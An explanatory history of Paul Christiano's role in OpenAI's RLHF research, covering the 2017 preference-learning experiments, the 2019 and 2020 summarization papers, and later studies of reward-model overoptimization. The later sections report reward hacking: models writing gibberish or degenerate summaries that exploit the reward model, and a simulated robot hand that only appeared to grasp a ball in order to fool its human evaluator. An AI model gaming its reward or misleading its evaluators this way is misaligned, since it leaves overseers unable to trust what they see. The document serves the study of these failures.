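# Paul Christiano's role in OpenAI's work on training language models from human feedback

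## The method, and the record of who did what at OpenAI

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that score well on a reward learned from people's judgments. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind got it working in 2017 on simulated robots and video games. OpenAI then applied it to language models and later used it to train ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, who had just finished a doctorate in theoretical computer science, worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to the start of 2021. In the later part of that period he led the company's language model alignment team, alignment being the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want.

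Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that scores what the model does. In a video game, the game's score can serve as the reward. For many other tasks, nobody knows how to write the formula, even though almost anyone can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). If the designer writes a rough formula, the robot often satisfies it without doing what the designer wanted. A person could demonstrate some tasks instead, but can't easily show how a machine with many joints and no human shape should move. Grading every attempt would take too much of a person's time, because these systems learn from hundreds or thousands of hours of trial and error. RLHF reduces the amount of human grading needed by training a second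 network to predict the person's judgments and using its predictions as the reward.

### The three steps

With language models, the method starts from a pretrained model, which has already learned to predict text from a very large collection. Researchers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further to imitate human-written examples. The result serves as the reference model. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. It starts as an exact copy of the reference model.

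The first step is to collect comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI's 2020 paper, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues showed hired labelers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) had reported that in early experiments people struggled to give consistent numerical scores, and that comparisons taught a model almost as much as scores did.

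Next comes the reward model. The researchers take a copy of the fine-tuned language model, add a new final layer that outputs a single number, and train it on the comparisons. Its number for an output A is the score r(A), and the scores turn into predictions about labelers like this:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a wider gap predicts a more lopsided one. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins in the same way. Because only differences matter, adding ten points to every score would not change the predictions. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero.

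In the third step the policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the summaries that scored better than expected more probable and the others less so. The language model papers use PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an algorithm designed to keep each update to the policy small. The policy does not train on the raw score, however. It trains on

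R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[policy(y|x) / reference(y|x)]

Here x is the post, y is the summary, and policy(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes y when given x. The subtracted term is the KL penalty. The average of the logarithm over everything the policy writes is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, in units called nats. The researchers choose the coefficient β, which sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence.

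Suppose the reward model gives two summaries of the same post scores of 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that labelers will prefer the first summary is 73%. Suppose also that training has made the policy 8 times as likely as the reference model to write the first summary, while the second summary's probability hasn't changed. The penalty on the first summary is β times the natural logarithm of 8, which is about 2.08. At β = 0.05 the penalty is about 0.10 and the final reward is about 1.40, still far above the second summary's 0.5, so training keeps making the first summary more likely. At β = 0.5 the penalty would be 1.04 and the final reward 0.46, slightly below the second summary's.

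If training continued until the average R could go no higher, the policy would give each output the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. At β = 0.05, this would multiply the odds of the first summary against the second by exp(20), or nearly half a billion, so a coefficient that small does little to restrain a long training run.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing into producing one kind of output repeatedly, and it keeps the policy's writing close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic in their experiments on style, where they asked labelers to judge only whether a passage had the right style.

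### The 2017 experiments

Christiano first posted about training AI from human evaluations in 2015. He later recalled that most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought the approach was impractical because human judgments were too expensive. When he joined OpenAI, he considered a cautious first project in which an algorithm would stand in for the human judge. Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that using real people from the start would be more convincing.

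Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games without showing them the true reward. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and marked which was better, or marked them as equally good or impossible to compare. Each judgment took three to five seconds on average. Meanwhile, the agent kept training against the current reward model, and the software kept refitting that model as comparisons accumulated. The formula was the one above, with each clip scored by summing its predicted rewards. The researchers also assumed that one answer in ten was random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. There was no KL penalty, since the agents started from scratch and had no pretrained model to stay close to.

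On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents that could see the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward, they did slightly better than the agents that could see it, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit earlier for promising behavior. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agents learned a good deal on most of them, but in Qbert they never got past the first level. In the driving game Enduro, they beat a standard algorithm because labelers rewarded any progress toward overtaking other cars. Each human-feedback result comes from a single run, so the scores on particular games are somewhat uncertain.

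The researchers then tried a behavior for which they had no formula. They made 900 comparisons themselves in under an hour, although contractors did most of the other labeling, and a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time. For the Atari games, they estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. At least for tasks of this size, these figures answered the objection about cost.

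The researchers had to keep gathering comparisons during training. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true goal. One agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same volley endlessly.

### From a failed prototype to the Reflection team

Christiano wanted to move to language models next. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, later the lead author on the GPT-2 paper, helped him build a prototype using LSTMs, an older type of network than the transformers behind today's language models. The prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had planned to finish a language version in the first half of 2018, but later judged that schedule too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

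Geoffrey Irving's team did finish one. Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017. Like Christiano, he thought language was the most important area to work on, and he was more convinced of it. In 2018 he started a larger team to fine-tune language models, which had to build much of its own infrastructure while colleagues were still developing GPT-2. Its first RLHF project became the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues. Irving is listed last, where machine learning papers often put the senior researcher. Christiano is listed just before him and is the corresponding author.

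Irving then left for DeepMind and Christiano took over. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in spring 2021, Christiano wrote that he would probably have gone back to theoretical work sooner if Irving's departure "hadn't left me managing the alignment team." The 2020 summarization paper dates from his time in charge. In a footnote, Stiennon and colleagues describe it as a joint project of OpenAI's "Reflection team" and list Christiano as team lead. In the acknowledgments, they thank Irving for guidance on earlier versions. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike, his co-author from DeepMind on the 2017 paper, took over the team.

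Most of this sequence comes from Christiano's recollection, which he wrote down years later. The author lists, the footnote and the thanks to Irving were written at the time and match his account. His account is the only source for the prototype with Radford and for Amodei's advice, though neither detail makes his part look bigger.

Christiano did alignment research at OpenAI, "eventually running their language model alignment team," as Filan (2021) said when introducing him on the podcast AXRP. When 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice, asked him on its podcast in 2018 what he did at OpenAI, he described the work of a researcher: writing code, running experiments, and figuring out which problems mattered and what to try next. Shorter descriptions of his job tend to oversimplify it. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, announced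 that Christiano was joining its board and wrote that he "led alignment research at OpenAI" from 2017 to 2021, which is too simple for the early years.

### What he wanted it for

Christiano did not think RLHF would solve alignment. The method depends on a person's ability to tell which output is better, and he expected that to fail once AI systems took on work whose consequences people can't evaluate. He also worried about a system that behaves well only while people can correct it.

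His proposed answer to the first difficulty was iterated amplification. As he explained it to 80,000 Hours, training begins with an AI weaker than the person supervising it, so the person can judge its work unaided. Once the AI is about as capable as a person, the supervisor uses several copies of it as assistants, and the group judges the next round of training. The assistants improve as the AI does, and the hope is that the group always stays ahead of the system in training. By the end, the person's own part is small. The method works only if training under a smarter supervisor produces an AI that tries to do what the supervisor wants, and if a person helped by many copies of that AI still wants the right things. Irving preferred debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge.

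Both proposals need a model that can learn from a limited number of expensive judgments, and in 2017 nobody had shown that this was practical with modern networks. So Christiano saw RLHF as the part to build first. He also thought other researchers would take its deeper problems more seriously once they could observe them in a working version.

Christiano stated this motive years afterward, but the papers show that the larger plan was in print well before people were arguing over ChatGPT. The 2017 paper raises the worry that the objectives people give to AI systems fail to match what they value, but it doesn't mention amplification or debate. By 2019, Ziegler and colleagues were citing both proposals as a reason to work on language, since an AI that helps its supervisor has to be able to talk to that supervisor. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the direction that interested them most was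 tasks that people cannot easily evaluate, and suggested training AI systems to help with the evaluation.

### Whether he invented it

The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, gave two versions of the common description of Christiano's role on the same page. He wrote in the summary that Christiano "invented RLHF" at OpenAI, but said in the spoken introduction that Christiano "helped invent" it. The OpenAI Foundation more carefully credits Christiano with "foundational work".

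The idea of learning a reward from people's preferences is older than OpenAI. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as work that Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer, Michèle Sebag and others published from 2012 on. The way Christiano's team asked for judgments closely followed a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone's TAMER, a system from the late 2000s, also learned a reward from people, but from ratings instead of comparisons. The formula linking scores to preferences goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952.

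The 2017 paper's contribution was scale. Akrour's group had worked on small discrete problems or systems with four degrees of freedom, using features that a programmer had picked by hand. The 2017 agents had dozens of degrees of freedom, or learned from the Atari screen with no hand-picked features. Short clips made this practical. The new experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's but less than ten times as much human time. Six people share the credit for this work. In the conference version of the paper, three are listed at DeepMind (Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg) and two at OpenAI (Christiano and Amodei). The sixth, Tom Brown, had moved to Google Brain by then but did the work at OpenAI.

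For the language-model version of the method, Ziegler and colleagues took the KL penalty from Natasha Jaques and her co-authors. Jaques's group had used it in 2017 to keep a music-generating network close to its original training, and in 2019 on dialogue, where the reward came from signs of human preference in the conversations. Also in 2019, Florian Böhm and colleagues used much the same method independently of OpenAI. They trained a reward function on human ratings of news summaries and optimized a summarizer against it with reinforcement learning.

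Christiano claims less credit for RLHF than others give him. When Patel asked him in October 2023 how he had chosen a research problem that became so important, he answered that RLHF is "very simple compared to many things" and that he had pretty much expected it to happen at some point. He described his part as "mostly a case of acceleration." The earlier papers and Böhm's parallel work support that account, though they don't show how many months or years he saved.

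## Two experiments on language models, 2019 and 2020

The OpenAI team published two papers on RLHF for language models while Christiano was there, both mainly about writing short summaries. Labelers rated the 2019 model's summaries very highly. The researchers were less impressed, and found that the model had mostly learned to copy from the text it was summarizing. For the 2020 paper they changed how they worked with labelers, and researchers and labelers then mostly agreed about which summaries were good.

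Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the numbers in a network that training adjusts. Two of its four tasks were to continue a passage from a book in a particular style, and the other two were to summarize Reddit posts or news articles. Labelers from the data company Scale AI saw four outputs at a time and picked the best. Labelers have to read the passage however many outputs follow it, so choosing among four gives more information per reading than choosing between two.

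### Style was easy

In the style tasks, the model read an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens (words or word fragments) and added up to 24 more. Labelers chose the most "positive and happy" continuation in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other. The researchers trained the models on 5,000 choices, then tested them on 1,024 new excerpts and decided each comparison by a majority of three labelers. The labelers preferred the trained model to the untuned one 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. Using 20,000 choices made almost no difference.

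The researchers also trained a model to score well on a sentiment classifier that had learned from Amazon reviews. Labelers preferred the model trained on human choices 77% of the time. Presumably a classifier trained on product reviews is poor at recognizing happy scenes in novels, and asking people avoids this problem.

For Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), engineers rewrote the code for the style tasks and got learning curves nearly identical to those from OpenAI's original code. They had to substitute similar text for some of OpenAI's data, which no longer existed in usable form.

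### Summaries that copied

For summarization, labelers made 60,000 choices. The model took up to 500 tokens of a Reddit post, or of a CNN or Daily Mail article, as input and generated a summary of up to 75 tokens. The Reddit dataset is named TL;DR after the abbreviation for "too long; didn't read" that Reddit users put before summaries of their own posts. Those summaries serve as the reference summaries. The table shows the share of texts on which labelers preferred the RLHF model's summary to each alternative.

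| RLHF model compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then RLHF | 80% | 74% |
| Reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The last two rows seem inconsistent, because a fairly small language model beat the reference summaries, written by the people who wrote the posts, almost every time but lost to a very simple rule. Ziegler and colleagues called the result against the reference summaries worrisome. They found that the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news.

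The model had no built-in copying mechanism, and it copied selectively. Its summaries of news articles began with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". The researchers called their models "smart copiers". But untuned GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so the reward model may have taught the tuned model only to copy.

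There are two explanations, both probably partly right. One is that copying is an easy way to stay accurate. The instructions told labelers to mark down a summary for including information that wasn't in the text, and didn't mention copying. GPT-2 was bad at paraphrasing. The researchers checked 30 of each model's summaries from each dataset. The copying model's were accurate 26 times on Reddit and 29 on news. The supervised model mostly wrote its own sentences, and only 8 and 19 of its summaries were accurate. It often swapped names or merged sentences in ways that made them false. A conscientious labeler choosing between a dull summary and a false one would pick the dull one, and training would then make the model copy more.

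But labelers also preferred the first three sentences to the reference summaries, by 97% to 3% on Reddit and 89% to 11% on news. In *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's post accompanying the paper, the researchers disagreed with the labelers. They found the reference summaries accurate and thought they captured the overall message better. They also suggested that labelers, who want to work quickly, were following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." Spotting a copied sentence takes much less time than judging whether a paraphrase is faithful.

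The agreement rates fit this explanation. With four options, two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. On Reddit summaries, two researchers picked the same one 61% of the time, two labelers 46%, and a researcher and a labeler 38%. (The last two figures are from the paper's appendix table. The main text gives 46% for a researcher and a labeler.) Labelers may have agreed with one another slightly more than with the researchers, as they would if they shared a shortcut, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure. On the sentiment task, where copying couldn't help, the order was reversed, with a researcher and a labeler agreeing 44% of the time and two labelers 38%.

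ROUGE, the standard automatic measure, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with the reference summary. On news, the copying model averaged 28.7 across three versions of ROUGE, compared with 31.1 for the supervised model and 31.6 for the model that had both kinds of training. The labelers nevertheless preferred the copying model to both of the others. An article's first three sentences, used as its summary, also scored 31.6, which makes ROUGE hard to trust as a measure of good writing.

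### Why nobody caught it in time

The researchers collected most of their summarization labels online, while the model was training. The system sent the model's latest outputs to Scale, usually got labels back in about half an hour, and retrained the reward model 19 times. The researchers reasoned that a reward model trained only on the untuned model's writing may misjudge the very different text the model produces later in training.

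Online data collection seemed to help. Labelers preferred the online model to one trained on 60,000 choices among untuned GPT-2's outputs in 64% of comparisons on Reddit and 65% on news. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, which doesn't match its results table.) Online collection made no difference on the style tasks. But results varied a lot between training runs. On Reddit, labelers preferred a model trained on 30,000 choices to the one trained on 60,000 by 60% to 40%, which is hard to explain except as noise, and the advantage of online collection could be partly noise too.

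The fast turnaround left little time to check the labelers' work. By the time Scale had identified a careless labeler, some of that person's answers had already gone into the reward model, and the researchers often learned of a drop in quality only after a run had finished. The setup was also hard to debug because a bug in any one part broke the whole run. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that they should collect labels in large batches, training a reward model and then a policy on each batch before gathering more.

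### The second attempt

Stiennon and colleagues did this in the 2020 paper, and they put much more work into the labelers. According to OpenAI's post announcing the paper, *learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than per summary, so rushing earned them nothing extra.

During paid training, new labelers learned which summary the researchers had chosen in some comparisons and why. Those who were too slow or disagreed with the researchers too often did not continue. Before reading a post, a labeler wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The labeler then read the post, compared two summaries and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours,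 and sometimes discussed disagreements on video calls.

Chance agreement is 50% with two options, so the new rates can't be compared directly with those from 2019. On a subset of comparisons that the researchers had also judged, labelers agreed with them 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The large gap between these two rates in 2019 had disappeared. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time over the whole training set.

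The team also changed the models, which were now in the style of GPT-3, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They started RLHF from a model that had already been fine-tuned on Reddit summaries with supervised learning, and this alone may have reduced copying. In 2019 the model trained with both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit, although that year's labelers liked it less than the pure copier. The team narrowed the Reddit data to 123,169 posts whose reference summaries ran from 24 to 48 tokens, so that length would distort the comparisons less. About two-thirds of the posts were about relationships. OpenAI released the labelers' 64,832 comparisons.

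### Better than the reference summaries

Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The larger RLHF model reached about 70%, partly because labelers tended to like longer summaries and the models learned to write up to the length limit. After a statistical correction for length, the larger model's figure was about 65%. Length explained about a third of the larger RLHF model's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

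The labelers also scored summaries from 1 to 7. They gave the larger RLHF model's summaries a perfect overall score 45% of the time, against 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the reference summaries. The biggest improvement was in coverage, or how much of the important information a summary included. In one example post, a 20-year-old asks for advice about a first-ever date, a bike ride to the beach. The supervised model's summary mentions the beach and a girl the writer met a few days ago. The RLHF model's summary adds that this is a first date, that they are cycling, and that the writer is nervous and excited. The reference summary calls it a first date "after 3 years in a relationship", which is rather misleading because the post describes an earlier relationship that never involved a proper date.

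Unlike the 2019 models, the 2020 models did not learn to mostly copy. Stiennon and colleagues found that 46% of the adjacent word pairs in the larger RLHF model's summaries also appeared in the post in the same order, compared with 49% for its supervised counterpart. The smaller RLHF model copied slightly more than its supervised counterpart. They also reported that simple extracts from Reddit posts did badly with the new labelers. On posts from the same source, the 2019 labelers had preferred the first three sentences to the reference summary 97% of the time. The 2020 team had filtered the posts, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is good evidence that much of the 2019 result on Reddit came from how the labelers were working.

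The larger RLHF model was never trained to summarize news, yet its news summaries averaged 5.25 out of 7. A supervised model also trained only on Reddit averaged 4.41, one trained on news summaries averaged 5.40, and the reference summaries averaged 5.54. The RLHF model's summaries were little more than half as long as the reference summaries, and OpenAI reported that the model did better than the references after accounting for length. The first three sentences of the article scored highest, at 6.23.

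This time the researchers reviewed 143 comparisons between the first three sentences and the reference summaries, and they mostly agreed with the labelers. In 20 cases, labelers had rated the opening sentences at least three points higher. The reference summary had left out a key point in 13 of those cases, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The references came from the "highlights" on the news sites, which were often written for readers who had already seen the headline. Even after a correction for length, the first three sentences were rated slightly higher. So the 2019 labelers probably weren't just being lazy when they chose the opening of a news article, and beating these reference summaries is less of an achievement than it sounds.

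ROUGE's agreement with labelers fell as the models improved, from about 57% on pairs of summaries from the supervised models to about 50%, no better than chance, on pairs from the RLHF model.

### How much the win means

The same pool of labelers supplied the training data and judged the results. Ziegler and colleagues had already called this kind of evaluation "perilous" in 2019. In *on learning to summarize*, a commentary on the two papers, the blogger nostalgebraist argued that people would naturally prefer a model trained on their own preferences to one trained without them, unless something had gone badly wrong.

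The objection is partly right. The researchers agreed with the labelers 73% of the time on the main evaluations, so the model hadn't simply picked up a quirk that only the labelers shared. But the researchers had trained the labelers to agree with them, so this isn't an independent check. The experiment does show that a group of people with a clear standard can pass it on to a model through comparisons, which is most of what RLHF is supposed to do. It doesn't show that the summaries are better in general.

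*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) later replicated the work by training openly available models on the comparisons that OpenAI had released. It used GPT-3.5, instead of the 80 contractors, to compare the models' summaries with the references. GPT-3.5 chose the best model's summaries nearly 80% of the time. It also chose the RLHF models over supervised ones at every summary length, so length alone can't explain the improvement. But GPT-3.5 isn't a neutral judge, since OpenAI trained it with human feedback too, and the RLHF models won more often when their summaries were longer.

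A larger gap in the evidence is that the experiment didn't compare the two methods at equal cost. Reinforcement learning for the larger model took the equivalent of one GPU running for about 320 days, and the comparisons took thousands of hours of labelers' time. The supervised models imitated summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Stiennon and colleagues didn't pay their trained labelers to spend a similar number of hours writing excellent summaries for a supervised model to imitate, because it would have cost too much. So the result of 61% against 43% shows that RLHF with carefully collected judgments beats imitation of mediocre examples, but not that RLHF is the better way to spend a given budget. OpenAI also acknowledged that its models had probably not reached human-level performance, since a person who tried could write better summaries than the references.

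The papers also don't show which change fixed the 2019 problem, since the labels, the models and the starting point all changed together. One commenter on nostalgebraist's post had tried the earlier method on music and failed. The commenter had done all the labeling, so careless work by other people couldn't explain the failure, and suspected that the reward model had been too small to learn subtle preferences. This is one person's experience, but it is a reason to doubt that the labelers' training alone fixed the problem.

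nostalgebraist also asked whether the reinforcement learning was necessary at all, or whether a model could learn from people's preferences directly. Later researchers found ways to do that. Direct preference optimization, as *Large Language Models* (2026) explains, trains on preferred and rejected answers with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning loop. Training on preferences has since become routine: *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, calls RLHF the "canonical approach" to aligning large language models and lists GPT-4 and Claude among the systems built with it.

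Neither experiment tested the case that worried Christiano most, in which people can't tell which output is better. Anyone can check a summary against a Reddit post in a few minutes. In 2019 the labelers often seem not to have done so, and the model learned to satisfy the check they made instead. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the summaries themselves, and in 2020 they could train the labelers because they knew what a good summary looked like. They could have done neither with work they couldn't judge.

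## What happens when a reward model is optimised too hard

A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, so its scores are reliable only for outputs that resemble the ones labelers compared. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce outputs with high scores. At first the easiest way to raise the score is to write better, and people like the results. But training also finds outputs that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. These errors become more common as the outputs become less like those the labelers saw, because there are no comparisons to correct them. If training continues, the score keeps rising while people's actual preference for the outputs levels off and then falls, which is called overoptimization.

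### Gibberish and a flipped sign

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue book passages without the KL penalty on drift from the reference model. They rewarded it with their classifier of Amazon reviews, whose score is the log odds that a text is positive. The model continued every passage with an exclamation mark followed by "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The average score was about 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive. Adding a bonus for variety produced slightly more varied gibberish with about the same score.

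This example isn't quite RLHF, because the reward came from a classifier rather than labelers' comparisons. But the classifier had the same weakness as a reward model. It had learned from reviews people wrote, so it had no examples of how to score a string of repeated adverbs.

The other episode began by accident when the researchers, while reorganizing their code, introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, so that training favored whatever labelers liked least. That would usually have produced incoherent text. But the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, which presumably kept the penalty discouraging drift, and the model stayed close to natural language. The instructions told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing but fluent, sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and found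 out only when training had finished. They suggested giving labelers a way to halt training, like the cord that Toyota's assembly workers can pull to stop the line.

The bug wasn't overoptimization, since the reward model correctly predicted what labelers disliked. It does show how little the KL penalty guarantees, since text can resemble ordinary writing and still be very bad.

### The 2020 measurement

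Stiennon and colleagues used human labelers to measure overoptimization. They took an earlier version of their reward model, trained on about three-quarters as many comparisons as the final one, and trained a series of policies against it, weakening the KL penalty to optimize harder. Labelers then judged each policy's summaries against the reference summaries, and the researchers compared those judgments with the reward model's predictions.

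With light optimization, labelers liked the summaries more as the score rose. With more optimization, they liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and then their preference began to fall. With the most optimization, the reward model was anti-correlated with labelers' judgments, so higher-scoring summaries tended to be worse. OpenAI reported that the best summaries had roughly the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the reference summaries, so the reward model was a useful guide up to about the level of the best human examples in the dataset.

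The researchers published samples from a policy that had drifted 250 nats from the reference model. Summaries had at most 48 tokens, so the policy had drifted more than 5 nats per token. On (geometric) average, it was over 150 times as likely as the reference model to choose each token it wrote. The larger of the paper's final models drifted 14 nats, which gives a factor of about 1.3 by the same calculation.

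One of the posts came from a 28-year-old man who wanted to take up gymnastics and wondered if he was too old. The heavily optimized summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends with a profane demand to change "this" policy, followed by "pls". The summary of a post about a landlord who won't repair a fridge is similar. It says the landlord "stubbornly postponees" the repair, which is "negatively effecting" the lease, and asks for help. The misspellings recur across summaries. Stiennon and colleagues noted that the summaries still give the rough gist of the posts. The reward model's scores evidently still depended in some way on content.

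### What the reward model had learned

The final reward models were good by ordinary standards. When labelers made small edits to improve summaries, the larger of the two reward models scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. When the researchers swapped who did what in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. On pairs of summaries written by the supervised model of the same size, it agreed with a labeler about as often as a second labeler did, roughly 70% of the time.

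When an edit improved a summary and made it shorter, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. (An appendix table gives slightly different figures for the tests on edits.) Given a post's title and the same title repeated twice, the larger model scored the repeated one higher about 42% of the time. The smaller model usually scored a reference summary higher after the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end, even though the test used posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice.

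That last failure may explain the pleas for help in the overoptimized summaries. Most of the training posts were about relationships, and a good summary of such a post often ends with the writer's question. A reward model could easily learn to favor any summary that ends with a request for advice. This is a guess, since the researchers ran the test on a later reward model than the one they overoptimized. If it is right, a small bias that hardly affected the model's average accuracy led to absurd summaries once a policy had trained against it for long enough. Accuracy on a test set doesn't measure how well a reward model judges the different outputs that optimization leads a policy to produce.

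Optimising for ROUGE, a hand-written measure of overlap with a reference summary, worked less well than optimising for the reward models. The researchers took up to 2,048 summaries of the same post from the supervised model and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. They did the same with their reward models. As they chose from more summaries, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE. The 2020 results therefore don't support going back to automatic measures, which people can overoptimise too.

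### A formula for the decline

Each point on a curve like the 2020 one takes a lot of labeling. After Christiano had left OpenAI, three researchers there, Gao, Schulman and Hilton, avoided this work by replacing the labelers with a model (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022). They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers to a broad range of written instructions, and the researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

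They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which involves no training of the policy: the model writes n answers, the proxy scores them, and the researchers keep the top one. Best-of-n also has a KL divergence from the original model, log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score R followed

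Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is measured from the original model's average, so it starts at zero. The coefficient α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the decline offsets that rise. This β is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty. The researchers fitted both α and β to their data.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, where R = 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. It falls to 0.75 at 9 nats and is back to zero at 16. Choosing the best of about 150 answers gives a divergence of 4 nats, and choosing the best of about 24 million gives 16. With these invented numbers, someone who used the proxy to pick from 24 million answers would do no better than someone who took the first answer, and picking from more would do worse. The logarithm in the other formula makes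 the decline much slower for a given divergence. The same two coefficients would put its peak at about 400 nats, although in practice the coefficients for the two methods differ.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they tolerated more optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. In these experiments the KL penalty worked like stopping the training early, which is the most awkward result for the earlier papers. At any given divergence the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty limited how far the policy moved without improving its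 direction. The researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

### Why quality falls instead of leveling off

When people select answers using an imperfect score, the chosen answers are, on average, worse than their scores suggest. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent random error, and both follow a bell curve. Picking high-scoring answers then selects for both quality and errors that raise the score, in proportion to their variances. If the gold score has three times the variance of the error, each extra point of proxy score brings an average of three-quarters of a point of gold score. The proxy score overstates the improvement, but under these assumptions more optimization never makes the answers worse on average.

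The gold score did get worse, so something else must have been happening. Gao and colleagues thought it was mainly that patterns in the training data stop holding outside it. If longer answers are better throughout the comparisons, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy keeps adding words after they stop helping. In other experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers to questions that needed short ones, and the length bias in the 2020 reward models is consistent with this explanation.

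This explanation suggests collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest outputs, as the 2017 and 2019 papers did during training. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, splitting the distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β × d × log k to the final gold score. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues left both assumptions for others to check.

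Removing the separate reward model doesn't seem to prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train directly on people's preferences, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The formula that describes over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, the divergence that a reward model can support grows with the logarithm, so using ten times as many comparisons adds about 2.3 nats. The slow growth is more certain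 than its exact form, because a plain logarithm fitted the results for the smallest proxies about equally well.

### What a gold model leaves out

No person judged anything in either of these gold-model studies. Gao and colleagues named this as their main limitation. Their experiment captures the gap between a reward model and the labels it learned from, but real labels can also differ from what people want. In the 2017 work, a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball because that convinced the person watching. The copied summaries of 2019 came from a similar gap, and even a reward model that matched its labels perfectly would have reproduced both mistakes.

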